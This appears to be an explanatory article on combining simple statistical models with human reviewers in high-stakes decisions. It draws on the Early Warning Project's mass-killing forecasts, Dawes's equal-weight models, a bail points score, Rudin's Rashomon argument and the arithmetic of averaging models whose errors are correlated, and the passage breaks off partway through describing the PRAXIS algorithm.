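# Combining several simple models with human judgement in high-stakes decisions

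## What is the design, and how does it work in one real case?

In some organisations, the person making a high-stakes decision consults several small statistical models and considers their outputs alongside whatever else they know about the case. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant may work this way, as may an office that warns governments of mass killings. The person looks for relevant information missing from the models, which apply the same calculations to every case.

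A simple model is a statistical model small enough for a person to read and work through by hand, such as a points score, a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a regression on a few variables. A complex model has too many parts for that. For example, a random forest combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. A person could read any one tree but could not follow the whole forest. An ensemble is several models that predict the same thing. The organisation using it averages their outputs, puts them to a vote or shows them side by side. The reviewer is the person who sees the case and the outputs and makes or approves the decision. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

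The design counts as decision support because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In an automated decision, the output takes effect by itself, as when a bank's system declines a card payment and no employee checks it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a reviewer who approves every recommendation has more or less automated the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, makes reviewers more likely to do this.

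A decision is high-stakes when errors cause serious harm, the decision is hard to reverse, and the people it affects can demand reasons for it. Jailing a defendant before trial meets all three conditions because no later ruling can give back the weeks spent in jail, and the defendant's lawyer can ask for reasons. A warning of mass killing meets the third condition less well because the civilians at risk can rarely ask for reasons. Instead, the officials who must decide where to send money and diplomats ask for them.

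### The Early Warning Project at its launch

The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It launched publicly in September 2015 with three statistical models and a separate pool of expert forecasters. Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who helped to lead the project, described the launch in *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015). The models estimated the chance that a mass killing would begin, defined as an episode in which a state or its allies deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians from a discrete group.

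Onsets are rare, which limits what any model can do. Ulfelder (2011) illustrates this with civil wars in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*. If five of 150 countries enter a new civil war each year, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the future wars and the peaceful countries, it flags four of the five wars but also 29 of the 145 countries that stay at peace. Only four of its 33 warnings are right. At 95 per cent accuracy, which Ulfelder did not expect to see in his lifetime, the model would still flag 12 countries, of which five would go to war. An official who can do serious preventive work in only a handful of places needs more than the list to choose among the flagged countries.

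Two of the project's three models were logistic regressions. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here the x's are facts about a country and the b's are weights estimated from past cases. *A new statistical approach to assessing risks of state-led mass killing* (2014), a post by the models' builder, describes the three models. The first followed the political scientist Barbara Harff, who traced genocide to the character of a regime. Her risk factors include authoritarian rule, an exclusionary ideology among the elite and little foreign trade. Her published model covered only countries already in civil war or adverse regime change, such as an abrupt shift towards authoritarian rule, so the builder extended it to other countries by adding a forecast of political instability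 as an input. The second model was based on the theory that rulers kill when they fear losing power. Its only two inputs were the predicted chances of a civil war and of a coup attempt, each from a separate logistic regression. The third was a random forest, which searched for patterns in the variables from the other two models and a few more.

So the best-known example of the design never fully followed it. The random forest is complex, and a reader who wants to check the second model has to examine two more regressions to see where its inputs came from.

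The project averaged the three forecasts with equal weights because, with so few onsets on record, weights tuned to past data would partly have fitted chance patterns in that data. Ulfelder tested the models by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting them on nine-tenths of the country-years from 1960 to 2011 and scoring them on the remaining tenth. He used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen country-year with an onset gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The random forest scored in the low 0.80s and the two regressions in the high 0.70s. The average beat the forest, "albeit not by much". These scores are probably somewhat too high for all the models, because Ulfelder split the country-years at random in *earlywarningproject-statrisk-replication*, and a country changes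 so little from one year to the next that the training data can contain near-copies of a test case.

### Why the experts stayed separate

Members of the opinion pool estimated the probability of events happening by a set date, such as a new mass killing in Yemen before 2016. They chose which questions to answer and could see the group's current estimate. They also argued with one another and revised their estimates when the news changed. The project did not combine their probabilities mathematically with those of the models. Ulfelder told The Monkey Cage that the project tried instead to exploit how the two complement each other, but he gave no explicit reason for not combining them.

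The set-up suggests some reasons for keeping the statistical assessments and the expert pool separate. Weighting them sensibly would have required a record of each one's accuracy, and in 2015 the assessments were two years old and the pool a little over one. They also measured different things. Every question in the pool had a closing date, but the models used the latest available value of each input, some from the previous year and some older, and their builder conceded that the resulting probabilities no longer referred to any definite period. Merging the two would also have defeated one purpose of asking experts. Participants in the planning seminar behind the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Developing a Public Early Warning System for Genocide and Mass Killing* (2011) wanted an expert survey partly as a baseline for judging the models.

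The models rated every country in the world on one scale, including those nobody was watching. Their ratings did not reflect the current month's news, because most of their data arrived once a year and several months late. The pool of experts had the opposite strengths. Beieler's *Complementary Approaches to Forecasting Political Events* describes the models as producing a watch list and the experts as distinguishing among the countries on it. No country on the list it discusses had a risk above 15 per cent, so the models provided a ranking more than a prediction. South Sudan is an example of how the models and experts were combined. According to a post on the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's blog, the country already ranked among those at greatest statistical risk when fighting threatened to spread, and these two facts together prompted a new question to the pool.

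The clearest example of the pool's speed is Myanmar in 2017, after the project had opened the pool to the public. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Opinion Pool Update* reports that forecasters put the country's risk at 8 per cent on 31 August and 55 per cent on 18 September. A model that uses annual data cannot change that quickly. But the attacks on the Rohingya that drove the rise had begun on 25 August, so the forecasters were reacting to events more than predicting them. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* dates the onset of mass killing in Myanmar even earlier, to 2016.

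### The project now

The Early Warning Project gave up its ensemble in 2017. Its *Methodology* explains that staff compared several algorithms, including an average of multiple models, and chose a single logistic regression whose accuracy "compared well" with the alternatives and whose results were relatively easy to interpret. They also added killings by non-state groups and lengthened the forecast window from one year to two.

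The regression uses the elastic net. Ordinary regression picks the weights, b, that best fit past data. The elastic net adds a penalty for large weights, λ[α Σ|b| + (1 − α) Σb²/2], where λ sets the size of the penalty and α sets the mix of its two terms. The squared term shrinks large weights, and the absolute-value term sets some to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. This makes the model less likely to fit patterns that occurred in the historical record by chance.

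With about thirty candidate variables, the result is a borderline case of a simple model. Few people would compute a country's score by hand, but the project publishes the weights, so anyone with a spreadsheet can trace how a score arose. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) describes the same type of regression. For 2025–26, the project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* lists 30 variables without naming the algorithm, though the methodology page still lists the single regression as the current model. The assessment uses data from 2024 to rank 168 countries, with Myanmar, Chad and Sudan at the top. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India ranks fourth, with a 7.5 per cent chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026.

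The Early Warning Project has also paused its forecasting pool to analyse the data collected so far, according to its *About Crowd Forecasting* page. The page still describes an annual December survey in which volunteers see pairs of countries and pick the one at greater risk, but participation fell from 10,825 votes in 2018 to 1,148 in 2021, cast by at most 41 people. In the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Early Warning Comparison Survey*, the project's staff wrote that they did not know how accurate the survey was and that the statistical model had a much firmer basis. The latest survey launch notice listed on the museum's blog dates from December 2021.

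Only one fairly readable model and the analysts who use its list remain. The analysts' work is less formal than the pool's was. The museum's staff treat the ranking as one input when they choose countries for closer study. They also weigh whether they can do field research there, whether they can work with the communities at risk, and whether the country gets less attention than its risk deserves. They investigate when a result clashes with what experts expect. Landau, in *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Indonesia, a large democracy that surprised readers by ranking 14th in 2023–24. Country specialists pointed to rising violence between the government and supporters of independence in Papua. In this case the model's output corrected a human assumption, whereas people usually think of human review as a way to correct the model.

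### Why practitioners favour the design

Accuracy is the reason they give most often. Ulfelder told The Monkey Cage that combining several models "almost always" gives better forecasts than relying on one, and he held that even simple models usually predict political events better than subject experts do. The project's history supports the first claim only weakly. Averaging produced a small gain in 2014, but in 2017 the staff judged that one regression did well enough without averaging. That regression is useful but imprecise. In a retrospective test from 1994 onwards, the version in use in 2020 placed 21 of 33 onsets in its yearly top 30, but when the Early Warning Project counted every country with a risk of 4 per cent or more as a warning, it found about twenty false alarms for each onset.

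A second reason is that people can check how a simple model reached its output. A reviewer who sees that a coup attempt pushed a country up the ranking can ask whether the attempt really happened. But the weights that explain a country's score do not explain what causes the danger. Countries that have not accepted a certain human rights protocol score higher, yet the Early Warning Project warns that getting them to accept it would not necessarily prevent any killing.

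Defenders of the design also want a named person to be responsible for the decision, because a court or legislature cannot hold a model to account. The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 follows this pattern. It directs the president, in coordination with senior officials, to select priority countries for American efforts against violent conflict, and it lists a country's rank in the project's assessment among the grounds for the choice. Congress can hold the president to account for the selection, but a signature does not show whether the person who signed weighed the evidence.

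Finally, practitioners expect a person to handle cases that the data do not cover. Of the 12 onsets outside the top 30 in the retrospective test, three (Somalia in 2007, Syria in 2011 and Syria in 2012) had no forecast because data were missing. The 2024–25 assessment appeared in December 2024 but used data that ended in 2023, so it did not account for the 2024 violence against protesters in Bangladesh. Anyone who read the news knew about the violence, but would not necessarily have estimated the risk correctly. The expectation that reviewers improve on the models in such cases needs testing as much as the other three claims do.

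### Two meanings of "better together"

The claim that people and models do better together can mean either augmentation or synergy. Augmentation means that a person with a model does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either one alone.

Suppose that, out of 100 release decisions, the reviewer alone gets 70 right, the ensemble alone gets 80 right, and the reviewer who sees the ensemble's outputs gets 76 right. This is augmentation, because the reviewer does better with the ensemble than without it, but it isn't synergy, because the ensemble does better alone.

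The four lost cases come from overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or introduces one. For example, 16 overrides that correct 6 errors and introduce 10 would lower the number of correct decisions from 80 to 76. To beat the ensemble, the reviewer has to be right in more than half of the overrides. A reviewer who falls short of that can still do much better than they did without the models.

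The relevant standard depends on the alternative. If law or custom rules out letting a model decide, the choice is between a reviewer with models and a reviewer without them, so augmentation is enough to justify the models. But augmentation does not justify keeping a reviewer if the organisation could let the models decide. Without synergy, the reviewer lowers accuracy, and the only reasons to keep one are responsibility and cases outside the data. Counting correct decisions also treats all errors as equal. If a missed mass killing is far worse than a false alarm, a reviewer who turns ten correct outputs into false alarms but corrects six missed warnings may have made better decisions overall than the models, even with 76 correct decisions to their 80.

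## How accurate are simple models compared with experts and with complex models?

Ulfelder's view that simple models usually predict better than subject experts echoes an old dispute in psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, also called mechanical prediction, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the studies in Meehl's book favoured the formula. By 1965 Meehl could find only one study in which the experts had predicted better, and another psychologist soon disputed it.

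*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most of the other studies must have been close to ties, because *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reports that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert across 136 studies. An organisation that replaced its experts with a formula would therefore often have gained little accuracy but seldom lost any.

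Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same recorded variables. This finding is only about how well each combines information, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who also has information the model lacks.

### Why equal weights work

Most of the formulas in this literature had weights chosen to fit past data as closely as possible. Dawes calls such a formula a proper linear model. In an improper linear model, the weights are set some other way, such as by guessing or by giving every variable the same weight. Someone still has to choose sensible variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes showed that improper models also beat the experts and sometimes beat the proper models.

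One of Dawes's examples concerns 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He predicted the faculty's later ratings of them from an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's first college. He standardised the variables, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that a test score of 700 would not outweigh a grade average of 3.5. He then added the three together. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.38 for a regression that took its weights from half of the students and was tested on the rest, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

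A made-up case with three variables shows why equal weights lose so little. Suppose that the best possible weights are 3 for the test score, 2 for grades and 1 for the college, and that the three standardised variables are uncorrelated. The correlation between the best score and an equally weighted score is then

(3×1 + 2×1 + 1×1) / (√(3² + 2² + 1²) × √(1² + 1² + 1²)) = 6 / (3.74 × 1.73) ≈ 0.93

If the best score has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.93 × 0.50, or about 0.46. Applicants who are strong on all three variables rank near the top on both scores, and those who are weak on all three rank near the bottom, so the scores disagree mainly about applicants who are strong on one variable and weak on another. The loss is smaller when the variables rise and fall together, as grades and test scores tend to. With a correlation of 0.3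 between each pair of variables, the two scores correlate at about 0.97.

But nobody knows the best weights, so a regression has to estimate them. In a small sample, a few unusual students can change the estimates a lot. Suppose the estimates are 4, 1 and −1, so a more selective college counts against an applicant. By the same calculation, the resulting score correlates only 0.82 with the best score and 0.41 with the outcome, which is worse than equal weights. The equal weights avoided this mistake because a person had already decided that a selective college should count in an applicant's favour.

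Dawes's rule of thumb was to have 15 or 20 cases per variable before trusting estimated weights over equal ones. The table illustrates this with three of the data sets he discusses. Its last three columns show correlations with the true outcome.

| Prediction | Cases | Variables | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
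| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The regression clearly beat equal weights when there were 78 patients per variable, but equal weights were slightly ahead when there were nine students per variable. The rule of thumb is only a rough guide. It implies that the Oregon regression, with about 18 students per variable in the half of the sample that supplied its weights, should have roughly matched equal weights, but the regression lost. The Early Warning Project also had a shortage of cases, which is why it averaged its three models equally.

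The Oregon figures are a little unfair to the committee. Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had admitted all of them, so its ratings varied less, which tends to lower their correlation with anything else. The Illinois judges did not have this disadvantage, and they also did far worse than equal weights.

None of these scores predicts very well, so a model can beat the experts and still be wrong about many people. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and one of 0.2 for 4 per cent. A dean who saw figures like these told Dawes, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that 16 per cent is still better than 4, and that the dean had no reason to think anyone could predict the other 84 per cent.

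Dawes explained the pattern by arguing that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

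### How to build a points score

Equal weights leave out any information in the data about which variables matter more. A points score uses some of that information and is still easy to work out by hand. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) describe a way to build one, which they call select, regress and round. The analyst first chooses k, the maximum number of variables, and M, the maximum number of points for any item.

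1. **Select.** Start with no variables. Add the one that most improves the fit to past cases, then the one that most improves it given the first, and continue until there are k.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression on those k variables alone, with the elastic net's absolute-value penalty on the weights.
3. **Round.** Divide every weight by the largest one (ignoring signs), multiply by M and round to the nearest whole number.

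For example, if the regression gives weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 and M is 3, rescaling turns them into 3, 1.75 and −0.75. Rounding gives 3, 2 and −1 points.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant without bail until the trial. In the jurisdiction they studied, the only legally relevant question was whether the defendant would come back to court. With k set at five, the method selected age, past failures to appear, the type of charge, unstable housing and the type of defence attorney. Unstable housing added 3 points, the most of any item, which may be statistically sound but would count poverty against a defendant. After talking with experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and past failures to appear. People overrode the method's choice of variables, a task Dawes thought people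 did well.

The final score looks like this:

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule is to release anyone who scores below 3.5. A 25-year-old who has missed court once gets 2 points for age and 2 for the missed date, a total of 4, so the judge would set bail. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 1 + 2 = 3 and would be released. A 19-year-old with a clean record also scores 3, all for age, and would be released too. Among past defendants whom judges had released, about 20 per cent of those with a score of 3 missed a court date.

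### The test on bail decisions

Jung and colleagues analysed records of 165,000 non-violent cases from one large city between 2010 and 2015. The judges released 69 per cent of the defendants without bail, and 13.3 per cent of all defendants later missed a court date. The researchers estimated that under the points score, 79 per cent would be released without bail and 13.0 per cent of all defendants would miss a date. Bail would be set for about a third fewer people, with no rise in missed dates. The score performed almost exactly as well as a random forest that used all 64 available variables.

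The share released is easy to calculate by applying the rule to old cases. The share who would miss court is much harder to estimate, because when the rule would release someone whom the judge held on bail, nobody knows what that person would have done.

To deal with this, Jung and colleagues split the cases into three parts. They built the score on the first part, using only defendants whom judges had released. On the second part, they fitted a separate regression to estimate each defendant's chance of missing court under each of two actions, release and bail. They then applied the score to the third part. They used the actual outcome where the rule and the judge agreed, and the regression's estimate for the action the judge had not taken where the two disagreed. Suppose the rule and the judge agree on three of five defendants, one of those three missed court, and the regression estimates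 risks of 70 and 30 per cent for the other two. The estimated rate of missed court under the rule is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5, or 40 per cent.

This works only if the judges had no useful information beyond what was in the records. A judge may notice that a defendant seems evasive, set bail for that reason and be right. The regression can't take account of the evasiveness, so it would underestimate the risk of releasing the defendant.

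The researchers checked this assumption in two ways. First, they repeated the estimate for each judge separately. Some judges agreed with the rule in nearly 80 per cent of their cases, so the estimates for them rested mostly on real outcomes. The estimated rate was around 12 to 14 per cent both for these judges and for the others. Second, they supposed that a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. This typically moved the estimates by about half a percentage point. A trait that tripled the odds moved them by about one percentage point.

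One point is more than the 0.3-point gap between the score and the judges, so a strong hidden trait could mean that the score leads to slightly more missed court dates than the judges do. It would not change the more secure finding, the extra ten in every hundred defendants who go home without bail. The judges may also have had aims that the test does not measure. Some probably considered public safety, although the law there required them to leave it out.

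The cut-off of 3.5 also involves a value judgement. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, used the same two variables with finer-grained points and a more lenient cut-off. That rule would have released 84 per cent of defendants, with an estimated 13.6 per cent missing a court date. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether sparing five more people in every hundred from bail is worth the extra missed court dates.

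Part of the score's advantage comes from consistency. Two defendants with the same age and record get the same score. Some judges, however, released more than 90 per cent of defendants and others only half, so a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on the judge.

### The test on 21 other data sets

Because bail might have been an unusually easy case for a simple model, Jung and colleagues also tried the method on 21 public data sets, for a total of 22 domains. The tasks included detecting heart disease, judging credit risk and telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Scores with up to five variables and no more than 3 points per item had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as ordinary logistic regressions that used every variable (20 on average). Random forests averaged 0.92.

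This gap could matter a good deal in a high-stakes decision, although the researchers describe it as smaller than one might have thought. At an AUC of 0.87, the score ranks 13 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. The random forest misranks 8 per cent, which is more than a third fewer errors.

Jung and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a rough score can stay close to a full regression. They treat the points score as the full regression's score plus a random error from the dropping and rounding. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, those with the outcome and those without, then

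AUC of the simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full score) / √(1 + γ) )

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the scores within each group. γ averaged 0.22 in the 21 data sets. At that value, the AUC of a full regression would drop only from 0.90 to about 0.88. The error shifts every case's score slightly, but it changes a decision only for cases near the cut-off.

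The formula assumes the full regression is correct, so it explains why a points score comes close to a logistic regression, but not why a logistic regression should come close to a random forest, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express. Logistic regression and the random forest performed almost equally well on the bail data, but were 5 points apart on average on the other data sets. The bail data must have held few such patterns that the random forest could pick up.

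### Rudin's argument from noise

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that accurate models don't have to be complex for most problems where the data come in a table and the outcomes are noisy. An outcome is noisy when cases that look identical in the data can end differently. For example, two 25-year-olds who have each missed one court date get the same points score, but one may turn up while the other doesn't. Rudin was replying to the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest and argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex.

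Her argument begins with what noise does to a complex model. Such a model easily fits chance patterns in its training data. An analyst who sees it do badly on new cases will restrict the search to simpler models. Among these, a larger share perform about as well as the best one. The set of all models of a given type that come close to the best is called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some very simple models, because a simple function can often stand in for a more complicated one nearby. (Finding those models takes special algorithms, which the next section covers.)

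The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple type of model can imitate the complex type reasonably well. Even then, the conclusion is only that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, and an analyst still has to find and test it.

Rudin also defines "simple" more broadly than Breiman did, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. He seems to have meant plain linear models and decision trees that early software built one split at a time. She includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a tree that a modern computer has optimised as a whole. She also counts generalised additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results. In a plain linear model, each extra year of age changes the risk score by the same amount, while an additive model can let the risk of reoffending fall through a person's twenties and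 then level off.

Rudin formed her view partly through work on New York's power grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and information on cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could also understand the regression model, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data and redefine the task.

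Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) make a more direct comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They used records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, with 23 variables each, to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments. Their own model sorts the variables into ten groups, gives each group a small score and combines the ten scores. It had an AUC of 0.806. The best complex model they tried, built with the popular boosted-tree program XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.800. It adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The difference in AUC is much smaller than the variation between test samples, so neither model was clearly more accurate.

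Chen and colleagues had cut each variable into intervals at well-chosen points, and XGBoost scored only 0.782 without that step. Logistic regression gained even more from it, rising from 0.771 to 0.801. This supports Rudin's view that care with the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The evidence isn't independent, though, since Rudin is one of the paper's authors and the team was testing its own design. The team's model is also only borderline simple, because a person can follow each of its ten small scores but few people would want to work through all of them by hand.

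### Where complex models do better

Rudin accepts that her argument doesn't apply to images and language. Very large neural networks dominate such tasks, where labels have almost no noise: a photograph labelled "chair" does contain a chair. Each raw input, such as one pixel of an X-ray, also means little on its own, so a points score can't sensibly assign points to it. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their tests for this kind of reason and kept to problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given variables.

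Many high-stakes decisions involve scans, case notes or recorded interviews. Before a simple model can use this material, someone has to turn it into a few variables, as the doctors did with the Hodgkin's biopsies. If a neural network does this instead, people can still follow how the variables add up to a score, but not how the network produced the variables.

Tabular data can also describe problems with little noise. In one of the 21 data sets, the task was to predict whether White can win a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king. The position fully determines the answer, which depends on where the pieces are relative to one another. Jung and colleagues report that all the linear models did badly on this task. Results like this raise the random forest's average advantage, so the 5-point gap probably overstates what a complex model would add in a noisy problem such as bail.

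More data can help complex models too, because a large sample makes it easier to tell real patterns from chance ones. That weakens the first step of Rudin's argument, but more data doesn't always change the result. The bail models were trained on roughly 38,000 released defendants, and the random forest was still barely more accurate than a model with two variables.

The evidence is weakest for comparisons with the strongest complex models. Jung and colleagues tested their scores against regressions and random forests but not boosted trees. Chen and colleagues did include boosted trees and several neural networks, but only on credit data. Neither study included pretrained models for tabular data, which are neural networks trained on many other tables before they see the new one. Pretraining may help most when the new table is small, which is also when simple models have their clearest advantage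 over ordinary complex ones. Rudin holds that complex neural networks, whatever their design, can't do much better than simple models on noisy problems. If she is right, pretraining should make little difference to a problem like bail, where most of the remaining error comes from things that nobody recorded.

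## What does using several simple models add to using one?

If one short points score can nearly match a random forest, an organisation needs a reason to build and maintain three. Averaging the models' outputs may improve accuracy, since their errors may partly cancel. Disagreement among the models may also show a reviewer which cases need a closer look. Both benefits depend on how often the models make the same mistakes.

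### What averaging does to errors

Suppose n models forecast the same quantity, such as the share of a city's defendants who will miss court each month. Assume each model is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero over many months, and that all the models have the same error variance v. Because the models are unbiased, v is also each model's average squared error. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. It is 0 if their errors have no linear relationship, and 1 if the two models always err by the same amount in the same direction.

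The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has n terms of size v, one for each model, and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair of different models. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so

error variance of the average = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each model has an error variance of 1, the average of three models with independent errors has an error variance of 0.33. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.73, and even a hundred such models only bring it down to 0.60. Adding models reduces only the part of the variance that comes from errors the models don't share. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) points out that the same arithmetic applies to investing, where owning more shares lowers risk only to the extent that their prices don't move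 together.

The formula also implies that small ensembles achieve most of the possible improvement. For any r below 1, three models give two-thirds of the improvement that an unlimited number would, and five give four-fifths.

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share. *DICE* (2021) gives a fuller formula, in which squared bias is a separate term that does not shrink as models are added. If the police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct, three models trained on arrest records will all overstate those people's risk of offending, and so will their average.

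When models forecast a number, averaging their forecasts never gives a larger squared error than picking one model at random would give on average. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) explains that the squared error of the average equals the models' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Say three models forecast that 13, 15 and 20 per cent of defendants will miss court, and 18 per cent do. Their squared errors are 25, 9 and 4, with a mean of 12.7. The average forecast is 16, with a squared error of 4.

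A majority vote on yes-or-no predictions can be less accurate than each of the models it combines. Suppose three models predict the same ten cases and each gets six right. If exactly two of them are wrong in each of six cases, the vote is right in only the other four.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Two models trained on the same records pick up the same chance patterns. If the few defendants over 60 in those records happened to miss court often, every model that uses age will tend to overstate the risk for older people. The models also lack the same information, such as anything that happened after the records end.

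Models share some errors because part of the outcome is unpredictable. When a defendant misses court because the bus broke down, every model that predicted he would attend is wrong. If events like this make up 60 per cent of each model's error variance and the rest is independent, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6. This noise lets a simple model match a complex one, but it also limits how much a second simple model can add.

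Large language models are far from simple, but they show how highly correlated models' errors can be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models forecasting 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging three forecasts cuts the error variance by 15 per cent at a correlation of 0.77 and by 53 per cent at 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answers if they came from the same developer or were more accurate.

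An organisation can make its models' errors less correlated by giving the models different variables, basing them on different theories or training them on different data. For bail, one score could use court records and another could use an interview with the defendant. Two of the Early Warning Project's three models were regressions based on different theories, but the three models overlapped in their variables and historical data, which may be why averaging them helped so little.

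Random forests lower the correlation by sampling variables as well as records for their trees, but some of the resulting trees are poor models, according to *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025). The formula shows how much loss of quality is acceptable. With three models, cutting the error correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the average's error variance from 0.73v to 0.53v, so the change is worthwhile as long as it raises v by less than 37.5 per cent.

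### Why equal weights are hard to beat

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a plain average of several models' forecasts often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle because, in theory, models that are more accurate or whose errors differ from the others' should get more weight.

The usual explanation for why equally weighted models do well resembles the one for equally weighted variables. Errors in estimating the weights can outweigh the gain from better weights. Take two models with error variances of 1 and 1.2 and an error correlation of 0.6. The best weights, about 0.61 and 0.39, give a combined error variance of 0.87, and equal weights give 0.88. An analyst who estimates the weights from a short track record might arrive at 0.9 and 0.1, which give 0.94. That is 0.06 worse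 than equal weights, while the best weights would have been only 0.01 better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research in which estimated weights were often further from the best weights than equal weights were. It adds that the best weights may shift when conditions change.

Equal weights are optimal when all the models have the same error variance and every pair has the same error correlation. They fail when one model is much worse than another. If the second model in the example had an error variance of 3, the equally weighted average would have an error variance of 1.52, and the analyst would do better using the first model alone. Equal weights also do badly when several models are near-copies, because the errors they share are counted several times.

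Votes among language models show the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a vote of 32 language models beat the average member on all three language tasks, but beat the best member on only one. However, relying on the best model requires knowing in advance which one it is, and these votes mainly protected against picking a bad one.

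### Listing every good simple model

Instead of designing three models by hand, an analyst can have a computer list the Rashomon set, the near-best models from Rudin's argument. If F is a type of model, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data (its error rate, for example), f* is the model with the lowest loss and ε is the tolerance, then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

For decision trees, the loss usually includes a penalty for size. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) add a tree's errors to a fixed penalty for each leaf, an end point where the tree gives its prediction. They keep every tree whose total is within a chosen percentage of the lowest. Suppose there are 1,000 records, the penalty for each leaf equals 20 errors and the tolerance is 3 per cent. If the best tree has four leaves and makes 300 errors, its total is 380 and the limit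 is 391. A tree with five leaves qualifies if it makes at most 291 errors.

Nobody can check every tree one by one. With only 20 yes-or-no variables and trees four questions deep, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. Exact programs skip the parts of the search that cannot lead to a tree within the limit, but they can still take days or run out of memory. PRAXIS is a faster program that approximates the set:

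1. It tries each variable as the first question, which splits the records into two groups.
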